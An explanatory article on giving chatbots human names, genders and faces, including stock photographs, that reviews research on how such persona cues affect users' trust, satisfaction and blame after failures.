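# Giving a chatbot a human face and a woman's name, and the ethics of using stock photographs for it

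## How chatbots came to have names, genders and faces

A chatbot, or virtual assistant, is software that answers people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Banks, shops and public offices use chatbots on their websites to handle routine questions, and technology companies offer general ones that will attempt almost any request. The software has no sex, age or appearance of its own, so whoever deploys it decides whether to add them. The name, gender, picture, voice and manner it presents to users make up its persona. Small websites commonly use a woman's first name beside a photograph of a smiling woman, often taken from a stock library.

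### The parts of a persona

Researchers use the term "social cue" for any feature that prompts people to respond as they would to a person. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, divide such features into identity cues (pictures and demographic markers), linguistic cues (small talk, emotional expressions, pronouns) and behavioural cues (emoticons, timing, gestures). For somebody setting up an assistant, the practical choices are these:

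- **Name.** It can be a human first name, an invented word, or a label such as "Help".
- **Pronoun.** The organisation may write "ask her" or "ask it", and the assistant may or may not refer to itself as "I".
- **Still picture.** This is the simplest kind of avatar, the picture or figure shown as the assistant. It may be a logo, a cartoon or a photograph of a person.
- **Animated figure.** A moving avatar adds gestures, glances and lips that keep time with the words.
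- **Voice.** Pitch and accent suggest a gender and an origin, whatever the words are.
- **Style of speech.** Greetings, jokes, apologies and a short pause before each reply all belong here.

A designer can choose a chatbot's name, voice and picture separately, but users put them together. Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha (2025), in *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents*, cite earlier research finding that a name and a voice are enough to give the impression of a gender, even without a picture. If a team removes the photograph but keeps the name "Sophie", users can therefore still see the chatbot as a woman.

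Díaz and colleagues also distinguish humanlike design, the human features a maker builds in, from anthropomorphism, the user's attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Either can occur without the other. People see happy or sad faces in car headlights even when the designers did not intend them, and some users of a very humanlike assistant never think of it as a person.

### From ELIZA to assistants without faces

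ELIZA, which many people count as the first chatbot, had a woman's name but no face. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the same typewriter printed the replies in capital letters. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and built a reply from the pieces, so a statement beginning "I am" could prompt a question beginning "How long have you been".

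Weizenbaum (1966) explained that he named his program ELIZA after the character in Shaw's *Pygmalion* because users could keep improving its language, as the phonetics teacher improves Eliza's, and because it too could be made to appear more civilised than it was. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because, he wrote, a therapist is one of the few people who can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the knowledge and insight the speaker then credits to the other party.

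*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, argues that Joseph Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and that its fame obscured this purpose. He was not trying to design a likeable assistant. The word "chatbot" dates only from the mid-1990s.

Forty years later, Microsoft built a persona with nearly every cue available. Ms. Dewey, online from October 2006 to January 2009, was a search page where a filmed actress, Janina Gavankar, stood behind a desk and commented on whatever the user typed. In *Not Just a Pretty (Inter)face*, a dissertation on the site, Sweeney (2013) reports that Microsoft had about 600 short scenes filmed as responses. The character flirted, insulted slow typists and posed with props. Sweeney interprets her as a "sexy librarian" whose gender and race shaped the search itself.

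The reasons on record concern publicity. Microsoft wanted attention for its Live Search service when Google held about half the American market, and it kept its own name in the background so that people would share the link. In its entry for the 2007 Cannes Lions awards, the advertising agency promoted Ms. Dewey as "the world's first search engine with attitude" and reported more than 20 million queries. Ms. Dewey did badly as a search tool, and a reviewer whose test appeared in Search Engine Watch's *Google’s SearchMash Gets Features & Microsoft’s Sexy, Experimental Ms. Dewey Search* waited about a minute for results that Live Search delivered in three seconds and found them no better.

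Siri began as a start-up's product before Apple bought the company in 2010. Co-founder Cheyer says the name had to be easy to remember, short to type, comfortable to say, and human but not too common, with an internet address available at a reasonable price. According to Engadget's *Steve Jobs reportedly disliked "Siri" name* (2012), another co-founder, Dag Kittlaus, told an audience that Siri means "beautiful woman who leads you to victory" in Norwegian, that he had worked with a woman of that name and that he had wanted it for his daughter. Cheyer preferred the Swahili meaning, "secret". He says these explanations multiplied after Siri was already the leading candidate, so the meaning probably mattered less than the spelling.

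Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. In Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon’s Alexa* (2016), the Amazon executive David Limp said that the name mattered for the personality it created. He added that the hard sound of the "x" helped the device to wake only when called, and that the name recalled the ancient library of Alexandria. The sound doesn't fully explain the choice, because customers could already switch the wake word to "Amazon" or "Echo", which Limp said worked equally well. His model, the computer in *Star Trek*, answered to "Computer". In the same interview he called Alexa "it" in one answer and "she" in another, which suggests that people may choose a pronoun with little deliberation.

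Amazon chose Alexa's voice separately. Miriam Daniel, a vice president for Alexa, said in Women Love Tech (*Vice President of Alexa And Echo Devices Miriam Daniel Explains Why Alexa...*) that the company had tested many voices and that customers had described the winner as "helpful, resourceful, kind and compassionate". *Voice Preference by Sex of the Evaluator* (2019), on the trade site Voicebot, collects similar statements from another Amazon executive and from a Microsoft spokesperson, who called a female voice "the stronger choice" for its assistant Cortana. None of these statements includes the number of people tested or the size of the preference. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice.

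Later products have followed this pattern less closely. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) reports that Apple gave Siri a gender-neutral voice option in 2022. OpenAI's ChatGPT went further, with no human name or face. Brünker and colleagues observe that it has no assigned gender and still gained a million users in five days. Most of today's general assistants likewise have a name and a logo but no portrait, though they keep many humanlike linguistic cues, such as writing fluently, saying "I" and apologising.

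Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest one reason why companies avoid giving chatbots faces. A visible face may make users feel watched, which may lead them to confide less. Gulati and Oliver offer this as a plausible explanation and do not test it. If they are right, leaving out a face is a design choice that can increase trust.

A small organisation that wants a face for its chatbot may have no budget for a photo shoot and no colleague willing to have their picture used, while its chat software displays an empty circle where a profile picture should go. It can fill the circle with a stock photograph, a ready-made picture that a library licenses to many customers for many uses. The photographer hires models, shoots general scenes such as "friendly customer service" and uploads the pictures without knowing who will use them. Finding a smiling woman in a headset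 takes a few minutes, and the picture is cheap to license. The licence is usually not exclusive, so the same woman may also appear in a dentist's advertisement on another site.

### Why people respond to the cues

A shop chatbot's name and picture can affect customers even if they don't believe it is human. The best-known evidence comes from Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University, who tested in the 1990s whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. They summed up the results in the phrase "computers are social actors".

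One of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers, as they tend to be when somebody asks them to judge that person's own work. Nass and his co-workers had 30 participants complete a task with a computer that communicated only in text, and then asked them how well the computer had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on another identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it higher, and their ratings varied less. A second study with 30 people found the same with computers that spoke, and neither study gave the computer a face.

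Nass, Moon and Green (1997) ran the experiment that bears most directly on gender. A computer with either a female or a male voice taught 40 people facts, some about "love and relationships" and some about computers and technology. The participants then took a test on the material and rated the computer on qualities such as competence and friendliness. The voice was the only sign of gender, and the researchers did not mislead anyone about where the voices came from. Participants rated the female-voiced computer as the better teacher on relationships and the male-voiced one as the better teacher on technical subjects, although the two were otherwise identical. The study tested three stereotypes and found all three.

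Men and women responded alike. When the researchers asked whether the voice had made a difference, participants called the idea of a computer with a gender ludicrous, and all of them denied holding gender stereotypes, according to Nass's later book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*. Organisations should therefore not rely on users' own accounts of whether a persona influences them.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew the sweeping conclusion from such results that people's dealings with computers and other media are "fundamentally social and natural", that this is true of everyone, and that thinking about it does not stop it.

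Later work gives reason to doubt that the 1997 result holds generally. Jones and Zellou's *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024) repeated the 1997 study's design with 85 American students and modern synthetic voices. Each student heard ten facts on each topic, one topic in a female voice and the other in a male voice, then took a recall test and rated the tutor from 0 to 100. The voice's gender had no significant effect on recall or on any rating. Competence ratings for the pairings of voice and topic leaned towards the old stereotype, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine. The study does not rule out a small effect, partly because its design was less sensitive to this pairing than to gender alone. Testing the pairing meant comparing one group of students with another.

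The students still judged the machine socially. They rated tutors with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than tutors with an American one, even though they remembered the facts roughly equally well with either accent and could read the text on the screen.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz object to the wider claim. They ran a laboratory experiment with a structured text conversation, and they argue that people behave differently with computers than with other people. Both findings can be true, because a user may be polite to a machine and still put less into the relationship than they would with a person. The evidence that people tend to respond socially to computers does not justify treating an assistant with a face as equivalent to a member of staff.

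The Stanford experiments also leave open why the tendency varies so much between people and situations. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed an answer in 2007 with three factors. People anthropomorphise more when:

1. knowledge about human beings comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them;
2. they want to deal with that thing effectively, which includes understanding and predicting what it will do;
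3. they lack social connection with other people.

The first factor explains why a picture can have a strong effect. *Are You Looking at Me*, Chicago Booth's account of Epley's research, explains that people know the world from a human point of view, and that eyes or a voice can be enough to make them draw on that knowledge. A persona's designer controls this factor most directly. The other two depend more on the user and the occasion. A customer who cannot work out why a payment failed has a strong motive to make sense of the assistant, and a lonely customer has a motive to find company in it. The same photograph may therefore affect these two customers far more than it affects somebody checking opening hours.

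### Social presence, warmth and competence, and trust

Studies of assistants rarely measure "humanness" alone. They often measure social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone rather than operating a tool. In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass (2004) played 40 people five favourable reviews of a book, either in five synthetic voices or all in one. Those who heard five voices liked the book more and expected the public to like it more. Their stronger sense that speakers were present statistically mediated the difference, although a machine produced every word in both conditions.

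Two further measures, warmth and competence, come from the study of how people judge each other. Warmth is the impression that someone means well, and competence is the impression that they are capable. Most of the words Amazon's customers chose for Alexa's voice describe warmth, though "resourceful" is the clearest exception. A persona can raise one impression without raising the other, and a kind assistant that cannot read a bill is of limited use to someone with a billing problem.

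Gulati and Oliver describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or good behaviour from the other party. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Operators of industrial machinery learn the difference through training, written procedures and long experience of the equipment's faults. Chatbot users mostly have to judge by the system's fluency and manner, and Gulati and Oliver argue that their trust is often higher, quicker to form and less accurate as a result. They base this on existing research and took no new measurements.

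Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is. Suppose an assistant answers nine in ten questions about delivery correctly, but only four in ten about refunds. A user with calibrated trust acts on its answers about delivery and checks its answers about refunds. A friendly face that makes users more willing to believe both will raise scores on a trust questionnaire, but will also lead more people to act on wrong advice about their refunds.

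## Deciding whether the assistant should look human: effects on trust and expectations

Companies usually give a chatbot a human face because they expect customers to like it more, trust it more and buy more. Many studies support this expectation, and *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) summarises them before reporting new experiments that complicate their findings. The earlier studies found that avatars can make online shopping more enjoyable, that humanlike chatbots can increase people's intention to buy, and that a humanlike interface can win trust by making a machine seem more competent. People also lost less trust in a humanlike machine when it made mistakes. Customers who see a device as humanlike may also be slower to replace it.

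Crolic and colleagues also list failures. Humanlike helpers in video games made the games less enjoyable because players felt less in control. Some customers judged a price rise more unfair when the brand seemed humanlike. Much of the research on both sides concerns cars, drinks, mascots and brands, which don't have to answer customers' questions. A company choosing a face for its chatbot needs to know whether the face makes the assistant seem more human, whether people then trust it more, and what happens when the assistant makes a mistake.

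### Humanlike design in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far, a two-stage study in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. The researchers did the work at Google Research, and Google sells its own assistants, but they state that the company had no part in the study's design or the decision to publish.

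The first stage was a survey of 1,100 people: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Each person talked with the chatbot for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, knowing it was a chatbot. Almost 68% then rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. About three-quarters of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike AI system, which gives the commercial case some support from users.

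The researchers also asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Around 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 22% the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul. These percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted the answers and the two people who checked a sample often disagreed about the labels. Still, they suggest that whether an assistant seems human depends largely on how it converses.

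For the second stage the team recruited another 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and varied two things about the chatbot:

- **Design characteristics.** In the humanlike setting, the chatbot had a human emoji as its picture and a local first name (Alex in English). It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the machine-like setting it had a robot emoji and answered quickly and neutrally.
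- **Conversational sociability.** In the humanlike setting, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the other setting it kept to facts and the task.

Combining the two factors gave four versions, and each participant used one. People who used the version that was humanlike in both respects rated it 0.386 points more humanlike on the five-point scale, about a tenth of the scale's range, than people who used the version that was humanlike in neither. The design characteristics alone added 0.204 points, and the sociability alone added 0.181.

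Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the increase as reliable across the countries they sampled, but in their country-by-country results, the fully humanlike version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States and not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed small effects in those last three.

The result for competence matters more to the commercial case. Humanlike design did not significantly change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, so it does not appear to have won trust by making the chatbot look capable, as some earlier research suggested it could.

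Trust did not rise overall either, whether the researchers asked people about it or measured it in a game. In the game, each participant received 100 points, convertible into money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Participants gained by sending points only if the chatbot returned more than they had sent. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

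The game measures only one kind of trust. Participants knew that the chatbot was playing to maximise its own points, so they were deciding whether to risk money on an opponent. A customer who reads "your refund will arrive on Friday" is deciding whether a statement is true. The conversations before the game were also about harmless subjects, and the researchers warn that people seeking medical or financial advice might respond differently.

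People sent more messages to the fully humanlike chatbot than to the machine-like one, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, so some users may have been matching the length of its messages. Longer conversations may be worth having for a company that sells advertising or subscriptions, but a bank that wants customers to find a form and leave has less reason to pay for them.

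Participants in Brazil and Japan differed most in how they responded to humanlike design. Brazilian participants were more willing to use the humanlike chatbot again, wrote more, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. Japanese participants who used the version with only the humanlike design characteristics were less willing to use it again, saw it less as a friend and said they trusted it less. These comparisons were exploratory, and because of an upload fault the team had not formally registered its analysis plan before it began collecting data. A company with customers in both countries has good reason to test its chatbot's persona in each, but not yet to design a separate persona for each.

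The chatbot in this experiment had an emoji rather than a photograph, along with a name, slang and uneven reply times, so the results can't isolate the effect of a face. The combined human cues, including several that a stock photograph lacks, changed participants' impressions modestly and their trust hardly at all.

### How much trust a machine lacks to begin with

A face could still be worth having if people trusted machines less than other people and a human look closed that gap. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) looked for the gap by reviewing 162 studies and pooling the results of 146, published between 2003 and 2024. Participants dealt with either an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, virtual human or robot, or a human partner who performed equally well. The review reports its results as Hedges'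 g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People's behaviour showed almost no difference in trust between machine agents and human partners (g = −0.02). Self-reported trust was lower for agents by 0.11, which was not statistically significant, though the evidence did not rule out a modest gap. The same body of research found clearer differences in other ratings, with people judging agents less likeable (−0.35) and less competent (−0.46) than human partners, although the agents had performed just as well.

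Appearance seems to affect how likeable and competent people judge an agent to be. Where the agent and the human looked different, the gap between them was −0.54 for likeability and −0.61 for competence. Where their appearances matched, the gaps were −0.06 and −0.17, and neither was significant. These figures don't settle whether a human face helps, because researchers can match appearances by giving both partners the same face or by giving neither one and having people communicate by text. The competence gap was also much larger for physical agents, such as robots, than for virtual ones, so some of the apparent benefit of looking human may come from being virtual.

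Together, the pooled results and the ten-country experiment leave little room for a face to increase trust. There is more room for it to make an assistant likeable, because in service encounters, the setting closest to a shop's or a bank's, people rated agents 0.59 standard deviations less likeable than human partners.

### Realistic faces and the uncanny valley

Once a designer has decided on a face, the next choice is how realistic to make it. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but feel uneasy when the likeness is close and still slightly wrong. The warmth returns, he suggested, when the likeness is complete. The dip in warmth is known as the uncanny valley.

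Researchers disagree about why nearly human faces cause unease. Some think that small faults in a face set off an old defence against danger. Others attribute the unease to uncertainty about whether the face belongs to a person or a thing, or to mismatched features, such as lifelike skin around a stiffly moving mouth. If any of these explanations is right, an obvious cartoon should be less likely to unsettle people than a nearly perfect human face.

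An experiment in Germany in early 2024 found the opposite. The researchers showed 491 members of an online panel a one-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was lifelike or cartoonish, and male or female, while the script stayed the same. The team had predicted that the cartoons would win more trust, partly because audiences are used to friendly animated characters. Instead, viewers rated the lifelike presenters higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence. (The presenter's gender affected only expertise.)

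The advantage was small, with realism accounting for roughly 1% of the variation in ratings of expertise, 3% for integrity and 4% for benevolence. Viewers also didn't find the lifelike presenters very realistic, rating them 2.90 out of 5 on average, against 2.07 for the cartoons. The researchers suggest that the uncanny valley may begin at a higher level of realism than people assumed, or that their presenters weren't realistic enough to reach it. They used only one video for each version, so smoother animation or a more attractive face could also explain part of the difference.

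The study has a larger gap for anyone deciding whether to use a face at all, because every presenter had one. A science museum can use the results to choose between a realistic guide and a cartoon, but not to judge whether either would do better than a logo. The viewers also only listened and asked no questions, so the presenter had no chance to misunderstand them.

A stock photograph is an unusual case for Mori's theory because it shows a real person and doesn't move, so the likeness is complete and nothing in the picture can look slightly wrong. The mismatch comes from the chatbot's replies. Crolic and colleagues cite a suggestion that humanlike robots unsettle people partly because they don't act with the ability their looks imply. If so, a chatbot with a flawless photograph could still unsettle a customer by answering a complaint about a broken camera with a link to the camera department.

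Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention the uncanny valley as one interpretation of their Japanese results. They propose that people familiar with humanlike machines may expect more of them and notice falseness sooner. However, the picture in that experiment was an emoji, which doesn't look much like a real person. If their interpretation is right, the problem was that the design raised expectations it didn't meet, which can happen with any face, however well drawn.

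### How a face can lead to blame

An expectation violation is the gap between what a persona led a user to expect and what the assistant delivers. It can develop in four steps:

1. **The face implies abilities.** People tend to credit humanlike things with agency, the capacity to plan and to act deliberately. They then expect skills that go with it, such as recognising emotion and communicating well.
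2. **The user adapts the request.** Someone who would have typed "return camera" into a search box may tell "Jamie" about the ruined holiday, the two earlier phone calls and the need for a replacement by Thursday.
3. **The assistant fails.** It recognises "camera" and "return", sends the standard instructions and ignores Thursday.
4. **Blame follows.** People hold an agent responsible if they think it could have acted otherwise. The more human the assistant seemed, the more its failure can look like carelessness.

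The evidence for these steps is uneven. Crolic and colleagues measured expectations and reactions, but the second step is mostly inference. The task also shapes what people want from an assistant. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a GPT-4.1 chatbot with sliders that changed its personality. Participants chose different settings for discussing a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team. The chatbot had no face, so a face would add to expectations people already have from the task.

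Many tests of avatars stop before the third step. *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?*, a conference poster, describes an experiment in which researchers assigned 1,064 people to a working prototype of a bank's chatbot with either a humanlike or a non-human appearance. Participants used it for requests such as finding out the bank's opening hours, and the researchers wanted to know which avatars people preferred and whether they would use the chatbot. This design suits the question of first impressions. But requests like these rarely leave customers feeling betrayed, and a bank also needs to know how its avatar will affect someone whose card has just stopped working.

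Crolic and colleagues studied that kind of customer, starting with an international mobile phone company's records of 461,689 chatbot sessions in one European country between September 2016 and August 2017. The chatbot's avatar was a cartoon of a young woman with long hair and make-up, and a profile page listed her likes and dislikes. Customers rated 34,639 of the sessions from one to five stars. The average was 2.16, so the company had disappointed many of them.

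Every customer saw the same cartoon woman, so the researchers could not compare a face with no face. Instead, they counted how often customers typed her name, and treated this as a sign that a customer was dealing with her as a person. They measured anger by the share of angry words in what customers wrote. Angry customers who used her name more often tended to give lower ratings, but name use made no detectable difference among customers who showed no anger.

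Writing for marketers while the research was under way, Hadi (2019) reported in *Humanizing Chatbots* that, in these records, humanising the chatbot improved satisfaction except among angry customers, for whom it had a drastic negative effect. The published analysis supports only part of that. It found no general improvement, and the link between anger, name use and low ratings only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Name use is also ambiguous, because a customer who keeps typing the chatbot's name may see her as a person or may be losing patience. The researchers found signs that some of the anger arose during the chats.

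They therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled both the chatbot and participants' mood. They asked 201 people recruited online to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that the replacement would come too late. To make half of them angry, the story added a delayed first delivery, time on hold and a series of unhelpful representatives. Participants then used a simulated chat in which they typed some answers and picked others from menus. The chat ended with a promise that a representative would contact them, which left it unclear whether the problem would be solved.

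Half of the participants dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center". The other half dealt with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote as "I". The researchers had tested the face and the name beforehand so that neither seemed distinctly male or female, and the face was neither warm nor cold. In a separate experiment they repeated the procedure with a story designed to make people sad. Average satisfaction, in stars out of five, came out as follows:

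| Customer's mood | Automated centre | Jamie, with a face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 | Difference could be chance |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 | Jamie rated lower |
| Sad (separate experiment) | 1.90 | 2.53 | Jamie rated higher |

Sad customers preferred Jamie by more than half a star, so a bad mood alone does not turn people against a human face. Crolic and colleagues attribute the difference to anger, which makes people want an obstacle removed, look for someone to hold responsible and become more willing to punish. A sad customer may value something that resembles company, even if it can't speed up the delivery.

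Another experiment in the series tested the first step directly. It found that a humanlike chatbot raised people's expectations before the conversation began, and that these higher expectations explained angry customers' lower intention to buy from the company again. This is the best support for the whole chain because it connects people's expectations with their response to the disappointment.

The face in these experiments was milder than the one in a typical stock photograph. The researchers avoided a smile because they suspected it might itself irritate an angry customer, and they avoided an obviously female face because earlier research suggested that customers vent more anger at female employees than at male ones. A website that shows a smiling woman in a headset may therefore provoke more anger for both reasons.

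### Failures with newer assistants

Crolic and colleagues collected their records before today's language models existed, and their experimental chatbot relied partly on menus. Current assistants understand far more of what people write, which should narrow the expectation gap. The gap may also shift to what the assistant is allowed to do, since one that follows every detail of the camera story may still have no authority to send a courier. Its fluent replies may then raise expectations as much as its picture does.

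Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested how people treat a chatbot after it makes mistakes. They had 244 people label 20 images with a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with prepared scripts. It gave the right answer for the first 12 images and the wrong one for the last eight, then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours. The chatbot was called "AI-Bot-002" and had a picture of a robot for some participants, while for others it was called "Jamie" and had a cartoon silhouette of a person seen from behind.

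People felt more sympathy for Jamie than for AI-Bot-002, although Jamie should have come off worse according to the expectation account. On a 7-point scale of feelings such as compassion and tenderness, Jamie scored 4.34 and AI-Bot-002 scored 3.71. People also wrote Jamie more supportive messages, but they were not significantly more willing to help with practical matters such as correcting a wrong label. A company whose chatbot makes mistakes would welcome the kindness that a human name and picture bring, but that kindness does not correct the mistakes.

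In the same experiment, a human name and silhouette raised the impression that the chatbot had a mind of its own by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while emotional wording raised it by 1.44 points. A team that replaces its chatbot's photograph with a logo but keeps lines such as "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible about this" may have removed the weaker of the two cues.

These participants had little reason to be angry, since they were in a paid study and did not lose a holiday because of the chatbot's errors. Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues came closer to a real service failure in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*. They showed 286 business students in Asia a picture of a phone chat in which a restaurant's service agent failed to book a table. The agent was a human, a chatbot with a name, a picture and first-person speech, or a chatbot without these features. The students then rated from 1 to 7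 how much they would avoid the restaurant.

Customers were most inclined to avoid the business after a plain chatbot failed (5.95), less after a humanlike chatbot failed (5.62), and least after a human did (5.31). The differences depended on the stakes. The scores were 6.02, 5.61 and 5.04 when the table was for a wedding anniversary, but the type of agent made no significant difference when it was for an ordinary dinner. Kuanr and colleagues attribute this to stress. A customer may feel that a humanlike agent can still be reasoned with, while a plain machine seems to leave no option but to go elsewhere. In their later experiments, a humanlike chatbot did better when it chatted sociably than when it kept strictly to the task.

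This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people react worse to a chatbot's failure the more human it looks. If inflated expectations were the whole explanation, the humanlike chatbot should have driven more students away than the plain one, especially when the dinner mattered. The most likely explanation for the difference is timing. Crolic's angry participants had been through delays and unhelpful staff before Jamie appeared, and were looking for someone to blame, whereas the failed booking was the first thing to go wrong for the students. The measures also differed, and a customer can give a chat two stars without giving up on the company. In addition, the students read somebody else's conversation in a picture, which is a weak substitute for having one.

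When people assign blame, they may not direct it at the persona. Kuanr and colleagues cite research in which customers blamed the company more than its chatbot, because they thought the chatbot had little control over events. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that people hold artificial agents less responsible than humans for what happens, though mainly in studies where people imagined the situation. An organisation can't rely on a face to draw criticism away from it. In Crolic's experiments, angry customers' disappointment with the humanlike chatbot also lowered their opinion of the company.

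### When a face helps, does nothing or harms

The customer's mood on arrival is the best guide to how a chatbot's human face will affect them, and an organisation usually knows something about that mood from the page where the chat window opens. Customers who have just clicked "complain about an order" are quite often furious, while those browsing for a lamp rarely are. Crolic and colleagues mention an estimate that as many as a fifth of calls to service centres involve hostile, complaining customers.

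A face is most likely to help when people want attention or reassurance and the assistant can do what they ask. Crolic's sad customers fit this description. The German viewers fit it less directly, since they heard a prepared script that could not go wrong. A face may also soften customers' reactions to an unexpected failure in something that matters to them, if the restaurant result holds in real conversations. All of these gains are in warmth, satisfaction or patience, and none of the experiments found that a face made an assistant's answers better.

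For short, routine requests, a face seems to change little. In Crolic's study, neutral customers gave Jamie and the automated centre similar scores, and the students booking an ordinary dinner did not care much which agent had failed them. Somebody still has to choose the picture, license it and answer for what it implies, so a company that expects no measurable benefit can use a logo instead.

A humanlike assistant does the clearest harm when it can't solve an angry customer's problem. Zhou and colleagues pooled studies that made a different comparison, between artificial agents and humans, but their results are consistent with this. When the two sides had opposing interests, people were more satisfied dealing with an artificial agent than with a human (g = 0.49), though this result comes from just six studies. There was no difference in cooperative settings. A customer disputing a charge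 may therefore prefer an assistant that doesn't look like a person.

Two of Crolic's experiments suggest ways to avoid the harm while keeping the face. In one, angry customers did not rate the company lower for having a humanlike chatbot if the chatbot resolved their problem. In the other, the penalty disappeared when the researchers lowered people's expectations beforehand. Based on the second result, the American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) recommends that chatbots play down their abilities at the start. Its example is the workplace messaging service Slack, whose chatbot introduced itself as "a simple bot, with only a few tricks up my metaphorical sleeve".

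That kind of modesty works best when it is specific. A customer who reads "I can track parcels and start returns, but I can't change a delivery date" knows what to ask for and when to look for a person, with or without a photograph. An organisation can also vary the avatar by page, keeping a face for general enquiries and showing a plain label on the complaints form, where customers are more likely to be angry. If it has money for only one improvement to the complaints form, it should improve the assistant's ability to settle complaints, because that removed the penalty in Crolic's experiment without any change to the face.

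## Choosing a name and a gender: what they change in users' judgement and behaviour

Crolic and colleagues tested the name and face of their chatbot, Jamie, to make sure neither had an obvious gender. Most organisations don't do this. A team that picks a photograph of a woman also gives the chatbot a gender. Experiments on how this affects users have produced conflicting results. In some, a male or female label changed how people behaved, while in others people rated "him" and "her" the same.

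### How a name can shape expectations

A user learns nothing about a chatbot's abilities from the name "Sophie". The name may still influence the user's judgement in three steps:

1. The user recognises a woman's name and, without much thought, treats the assistant as female.
2. That category brings stereotypes with it. As Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) summarise earlier research in *A Cracked Mirror*, people associate female assistants with warmth, friendliness and emotional sensitivity, and tend to prefer male ones for technical work.
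3. The user has a particular job for the assistant, and the stereotype either suits that job or doesn't.

According to the fit hypothesis, users respond best when the gender stereotype suits the job. "Sophie" should do well at comforting a customer whose flight has been cancelled, and "Thomas" at explaining a mortgage, even if the same software writes both chatbots' replies. Nass, Moon and Green found this pattern in a 1997 experiment with computer tutors, but Jones and Zellou did not find it reliably when they repeated the experiment in 2024.

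A simpler alternative to the fit hypothesis is that one gender does better whatever the job. A female persona might help everywhere because it makes software seem friendlier, or a male one might because people credit men with more competence. An experiment with only one kind of task can't distinguish between these explanations. If a male chatbot does better at a bank, it may be because a male persona suits banking or because it does better in any job. Most of the recent experiments used a single task, so they test the fit hypothesis only in part.

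The process can also fail at any step. Some users never look at the name, and others notice it but set the stereotype aside. A few exchanges with the assistant may also give users better evidence of its abilities than its name did.

### Whether a female assistant seems more human

*The most human bot* (Borau and colleagues, 2021) found that people see female bots as more human than male ones and accept them more readily. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), listeners rated an assistant with a feminine voice as more humanlike than one with a masculine voice, and rated a voice designed to be ambiguous in gender as more robotic than either. A designer who makes a voice's gender ambiguous may therefore also make it seem less human.

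*Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* (Nickel and Meyer, 2025) investigates this question in one study with avatars and one with chatbots. It divides warmth into sociability, the impression that someone is friendly, and morality, the impression that someone is honest. In both studies, people saw the female assistant as more sociable, and those who saw an assistant as more sociable felt more strongly that they were in contact with someone, which is called social presence. Morality did not link gender to social presence in this way.

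The distinction between the two parts matters more to an organisation than the overall effect, because a customer may find "Sophie" friendly without believing its answer about the refund policy. Nickel and Meyer varied the assistant's gender but only measured its sociability, so another impression that goes along with friendliness could explain the effect. This limit is common in research of this kind.

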